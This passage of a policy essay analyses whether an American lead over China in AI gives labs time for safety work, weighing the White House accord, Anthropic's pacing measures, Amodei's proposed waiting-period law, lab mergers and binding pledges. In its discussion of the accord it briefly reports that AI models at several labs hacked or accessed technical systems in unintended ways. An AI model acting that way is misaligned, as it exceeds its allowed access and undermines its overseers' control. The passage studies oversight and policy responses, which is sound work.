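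These claims are consistent if early leads last. The firms in Hörner's model race without a finish line but still have good reason to build a lead that a rival cannot recover from. But under s = Δ/e, a durable lead has much the same effect as a finish line, since a laggard that expects to stay behind for decades has a high e. So Anthropic can deny that the race has a finish line, but it cannot also assume that China would treat losing as a temporary setback.

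When a lead compounds, using some of it for safety now shortens the later lead by more than the time used. If a lead grows by half every year, using three months of it now leaves it four and a half months shorter a year later than it would otherwise have been. The reason to build the lead quickly is then also a reason not to use it, at least until rivals can no longer catch up. Amodei's proposal to slow down within the lead works best if the lead neither compounds nor disappears quickly.

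A more modest case for urgency does not depend on a lasting victory. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with early access to Mythos, fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. A head start of a few months gave defenders time to repair their systems before others had similar tools, and it would be useful again with each new generation of models. This argument supports keeping a steady lead of several months, but it does not show that the United States needs a two-year lead or that China must be unable to catch up.

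### What would show that a finish line exists

The clearest sign of a finish line would be a lead that grows even though restrictions on the laggard have not tightened. If open-weight models took longer to match the frontier with each release, while their developers could still copy methods and distil models, the leader would be pulling away by its own efforts. If the lag stayed at a few months while progress sped up, the capability gap would grow, but it would matter only to the extent that the leader could do something lasting with it.

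A finish line is more plausible if AI doubles the pace of research at the leading lab and speeds up its followers much less. If every lab gets a similar boost, the order could still change, as it did when a single release brought OpenAI level with Anthropic in September. Assessments like METR's at several companies would help to tell these cases apart, but nobody has published a comparable assessment of a Chinese developer.

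Epoch AI plans to repeat its invention test. If, on several problems, a model working alone matched a new human method and reported its results honestly, one of the main obstacles to a self-reinforcing lead would be gone. Researchers would then need to see whether the next round of improvements came faster or whether experiments, compute and manufacturing slowed it down.

A finish line also requires a way to turn superior AI into lasting power over a rival. Rendall and colleagues list some ways that strategists fear, such as finding a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers or building an impenetrable missile defence. Strong evidence for any of these would raise e sharply in both countries. Rendall and colleagues also cite analysts who expect countermeasures or espionage to make such an advantage short-lived.

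The strongest evidence of an acceleration would arrive late. Improvements in released models show up months after the research that produced them, and companies keep secret much of what would reveal an acceleration earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The review came out in November, nearly four months later, and recent estimates put the American lead over China at about the same length of time.

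## Whether the United States can act as one racer

A lead over China of a few months gives American developers time for safety work only if all of them take it. In Gan's model, three American labs with a one-year lead over China would use none of it for safety work, because any lab that slowed down would lose ground to the other two. Denying China chips doesn't change that. Something else, whether a promise, a law or a merger, would have to make the American labs slow down together.

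### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia is mainly a chip supplier, so the accord covers five of the main American model developers. Amazon, which also develops AI models, did not sign.

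Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator must assess the same controls, and an independent board committee must see that the company fixes any problems. The text, quoted at length in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), also commits the companies to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents of that kind.

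The companies' leaders had called for a slowdown before the meeting, but the accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI. It has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the four commitments into law later.

Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would still decide how much compute to put into capability research and would gain as much as before from speeding up. Audits could still make development safer, but the labs would offset part of the benefit by going faster. If audits made safety research 25% more productive and the labs kept the same speed, the risk of catastrophe in his main scenario would fall from 75% to 63%. But safer development would lead the labs to raise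 the share of compute they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk would fall only to 66%.

In his model, an audit cannot stop a dangerous AI system, so the model may understate what the accord can do. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, and an outside evaluator might persuade another company to do the same. But the evaluators report to each company's own board, so they would not tell OpenAI how far Anthropic's unreleased models had advanced. Rivals would need to know that to slow down together.

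The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which might give them a chance to discuss speed. Gan cites a law firm that says such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. He argues that regulators can distinguish agreements on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, though he does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

### When one lab slows down alone

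Anthropic went a little further two months later. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic has also delayed a pretraining run, the first large stage of building a new model. These are the clearest signs so far that Anthropic has slowed its own work.

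The effects of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay and 14-day wait are small. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated them with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, where he works. The pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), who wants development to stop altogether, calls the wait hopelessly inadequate. Even on his optimistic assumption that dangerous AI is six model generations away, six waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

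Gan's model shows why a single lab can't do much better. The table compares the risk when one of three labs limits its capability research and the others respond in their own interest with the risk when all three accept the same limit. The delays come from his formula for arrival dates.

| Limit on compute for capability research | Delay for a lab that keeps to it | Risk if one lab complies | Risk if all three comply |
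|---|---|---|---|
| None (labs choose 50%) | None | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 10 months | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 15 months | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 51 months | 57% | 6% |

One lab acting alone achieves 27% to 30% of what a common limit would. Even when it almost stops its research, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their compute. They respond less to smaller cuts, and at Gan's starting values they don't respond at all to a very small one. If the commercial prize were less valuable, they would respond to that small cut by speeding up.

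Amodei expects Anthropic's example to spread in another way, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it. Those companies then take more interest in the practice. This may well work for publishing risk reports or admitting outside evaluators, which take a lab little time, but a lab that copies a slowdown loses ground to any competitor that doesn't.

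Amodei accepts that his strategy works best for a company in the lead and that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as better practices. He doubts this is a good trade, because by Amodei's own account a company can set an example from second place.

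### What Washington has asked the labs to do

The federal government tried to influence all the leading labs at once through Trump's executive order of June 2. The order set up a 30-day review of powerful models, but participation is voluntary. Three months later the details were still secret, and in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups urged Trump to publish them.

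The June arrangement is a weak test of whether Washington can direct the labs. It could give officials an early look at each company's best models, but it gives them no power to hold one back. It also applies to releases and not to internal use, so a company could submit a model for review and spend the 30 days using it to speed up work on the next one.

The administration did not present the order as a restraint. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), praised Trump for removing his predecessor's AI rules and for an earlier order against differing state laws.

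To widen the American lead over China, the government legally requires chip exporters to get licences for sales there, but it relies on promises from American labs about how they will use that lead. Officials clearly can give orders to American technology companies, but so far they have not chosen to give labs orders about how to use the lead.

### Amodei's proposed law

In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to make such orders possible. Frontier developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training or internally using a new frontier model, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and independent evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

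The most direct limit on speed is a waiting period. It would initially last 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could then lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait is meant to keep AI systems from building their successors, which then build theirs, faster than people can understand what is happening.

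Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) separately used the same organisation's forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

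In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. But a delay of about four months is within the range of estimates of the American lead over China. If the lead is four months, a 60-day wait would leave American and Chinese developers about level.

The safety benefit would be real but limited. In Gan's model, if all three labs halved the compute they spend on capability research, the most advanced AI would arrive about four months later and the risk would fall from 75% to 66%. The comparison is rough, because a wait slows research differently from a cut in compute. Labs could also respond to a wait by putting more compute into the research the law still allowed.

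A wider lead over China would let the agency set a longer wait. In Gould and Bostock's results, each extra day of waiting adds roughly two days of delay. Using up a 12-month lead would therefore take a wait of about six months, and probably more, because the longer wait in their calculation added proportionately less delay. Amodei also supports three bills that would tighten chip controls, including the MATCH Act.

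### Objections to the law

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that a leading company wants rules that protect its position. Compulsory tests and resident evaluators do cost a small company proportionately more than a large one. A rule that slows all the labs equally also preserves their order, which benefits the leader.

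In the models, though, a common limit works by preserving the labs' order, so that a lab can slow down without a rival overtaking it. Sacks's objection therefore applies to almost any effective limit on speed, even one proposed by somebody with nothing to gain from it.

Some details of the plan also count against the charge. A rule that makes companies wait only after advancing the frontier, like the one Anthropic has adopted, would slow the leader and let a follower catch up. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that complying with the law should not protect companies from lawsuits and that states should remain free to pass stronger rules in most areas. A company seeking only protection would probably ask for the opposite of both.

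Lifland agrees with the plan's evaluators, tests and wait, but thinks it is far too weak. He would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research than block models whose safety has not kept up with their capability. Deciding which models to block requires judgements about risk that nobody can yet make reliably, and companies would contest them. A limit on compute is easier to check and is close to the common rule in Gan's model.

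The larger disagreement is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects a pause as neither possible nor desirable. Lifland thinks safety research will take many years of slower development, far more than any American lead over China could provide. He would pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If he is right, the United States would use up its lead long before the work was finished, even if its government could direct every lab.

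### Merging labs and binding promises

A government could also reduce the number of labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, regulation of firms' resources, devices that bind firms to their promises, and the entry of a cautious public developer can each leave people better off in some circumstances.

In Gan's model, merging two of the three racing labs would lower the risk roughly as much as holding all three to 10% of their compute. His formula implies that a single lab would behave just as the common rule requires, because it would have nobody to take the prize from and would bear all the danger it created.

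A merger also changes the result of the formula extended to several rivals. In the earlier example, an American rival limited the leader's safety to 0.5 however far China fell behind. If the two American companies merged and no other American lab was close, only China would limit the leader's safety. At a lead over China of 0.6, safety would rise from 0.5 to 0.67, and the risk of disaster would fall from 50% to 33%. At a lead of 0.3, the merger would not improve safety, because China already limited it more than the American rival did. Chip denial and mergers therefore help each other most when the lead over China is wide.

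Merging has costs that these calculations leave out. Gan's model has no prices or customers, so it cannot show what people would lose if one company sold all the best AI. Merging would also end the competition for staff that Amodei relies on to spread good practices, and one company's mistakes would matter more. In August, outsiders could compare OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's decision to carry on. If the only lab had carried on, they would have had no more cautious rival to compare it with. A government would also find it difficult to control a company that had the most powerful AI and no competitors.

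In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources raise the risk only when there are many firms. A limit on compute could therefore reduce risk in a crowded industry but increase it in one that had already merged. It would delay AGI in both cases.

A commitment device attaches a penalty to breaking a promise. Gan finds that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would fail, since each lab would gain by breaking it. Pledging to give away profits, as Bova and colleagues suggest, would instead reduce the incentive to race. If the prize made up a quarter of what the labs stood to gain instead of half, the three labs in Gan's model would cut their capability research to about 8% of their compute, the most advanced AI would arrive 11 months later, and the risk would fall to 49%. But a pledge to give away profits would have to be enforceable against a company that had just won the race.

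### Whether China is one racer

China also has several competing developers, among them Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, so treating it as one player is a simplification too. Its government probably has more power to direct them than the American government has over its labs. It has kept American chips from them when compute was their main constraint, which is a more damaging order than any Washington has given American labs. But it has not used that power to slow them down, and it rejected the calls for a slower pace in September. It could just as easily order the companies to pool their compute, which would shrink the American lead.

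Whether the United States can act as one racer matters for any agreement with China. The two countries set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents in September, which requires little control over companies. A deal on pacing would require each government to take responsibility for all of its developers. China might doubt an American promise that rested on a voluntary accord, even if it trusted the president who made the promise.

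### How much of the lead each measure would use

The table compares the delays each measure might cause. The estimates come from Gan's model and the AI Futures Project's forecasts, neither of which accounts for a response from China.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody, on speed | None |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | 4 to 5 weeks |
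| 60-to-90-day wait, set by law | Every frontier developer | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Merger of three labs into two | The remaining two | 10 months |
| Limit of 10% of compute for capability research | Every lab | 10 months |
| Enforceable pledges that halve the prize's share | Every lab | 11 months |
| Merger into one lab | The merged lab | As long as the lead allows |

Under the accord alone, the Δ that matters for safety is still the gap between the top two American labs, so a wider lead over China adds little safety. A legal wait would bring the relevant lead closer to the lead over China, but only for the part of the race that depends on AI doing the research. A common limit on compute or a merger into one lab would bring it closest, and either could make use of a larger lead than the United States now has. Chip denial would then have a clear purpose, since each month it added to the lead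 could become a month of slower work.

Congress has passed none of these measures. Amodei's proposed wait is the most modest of the legal ones, and its effect on safety would depend heavily on whether the responsible agency lengthened it as the lead over China grew.
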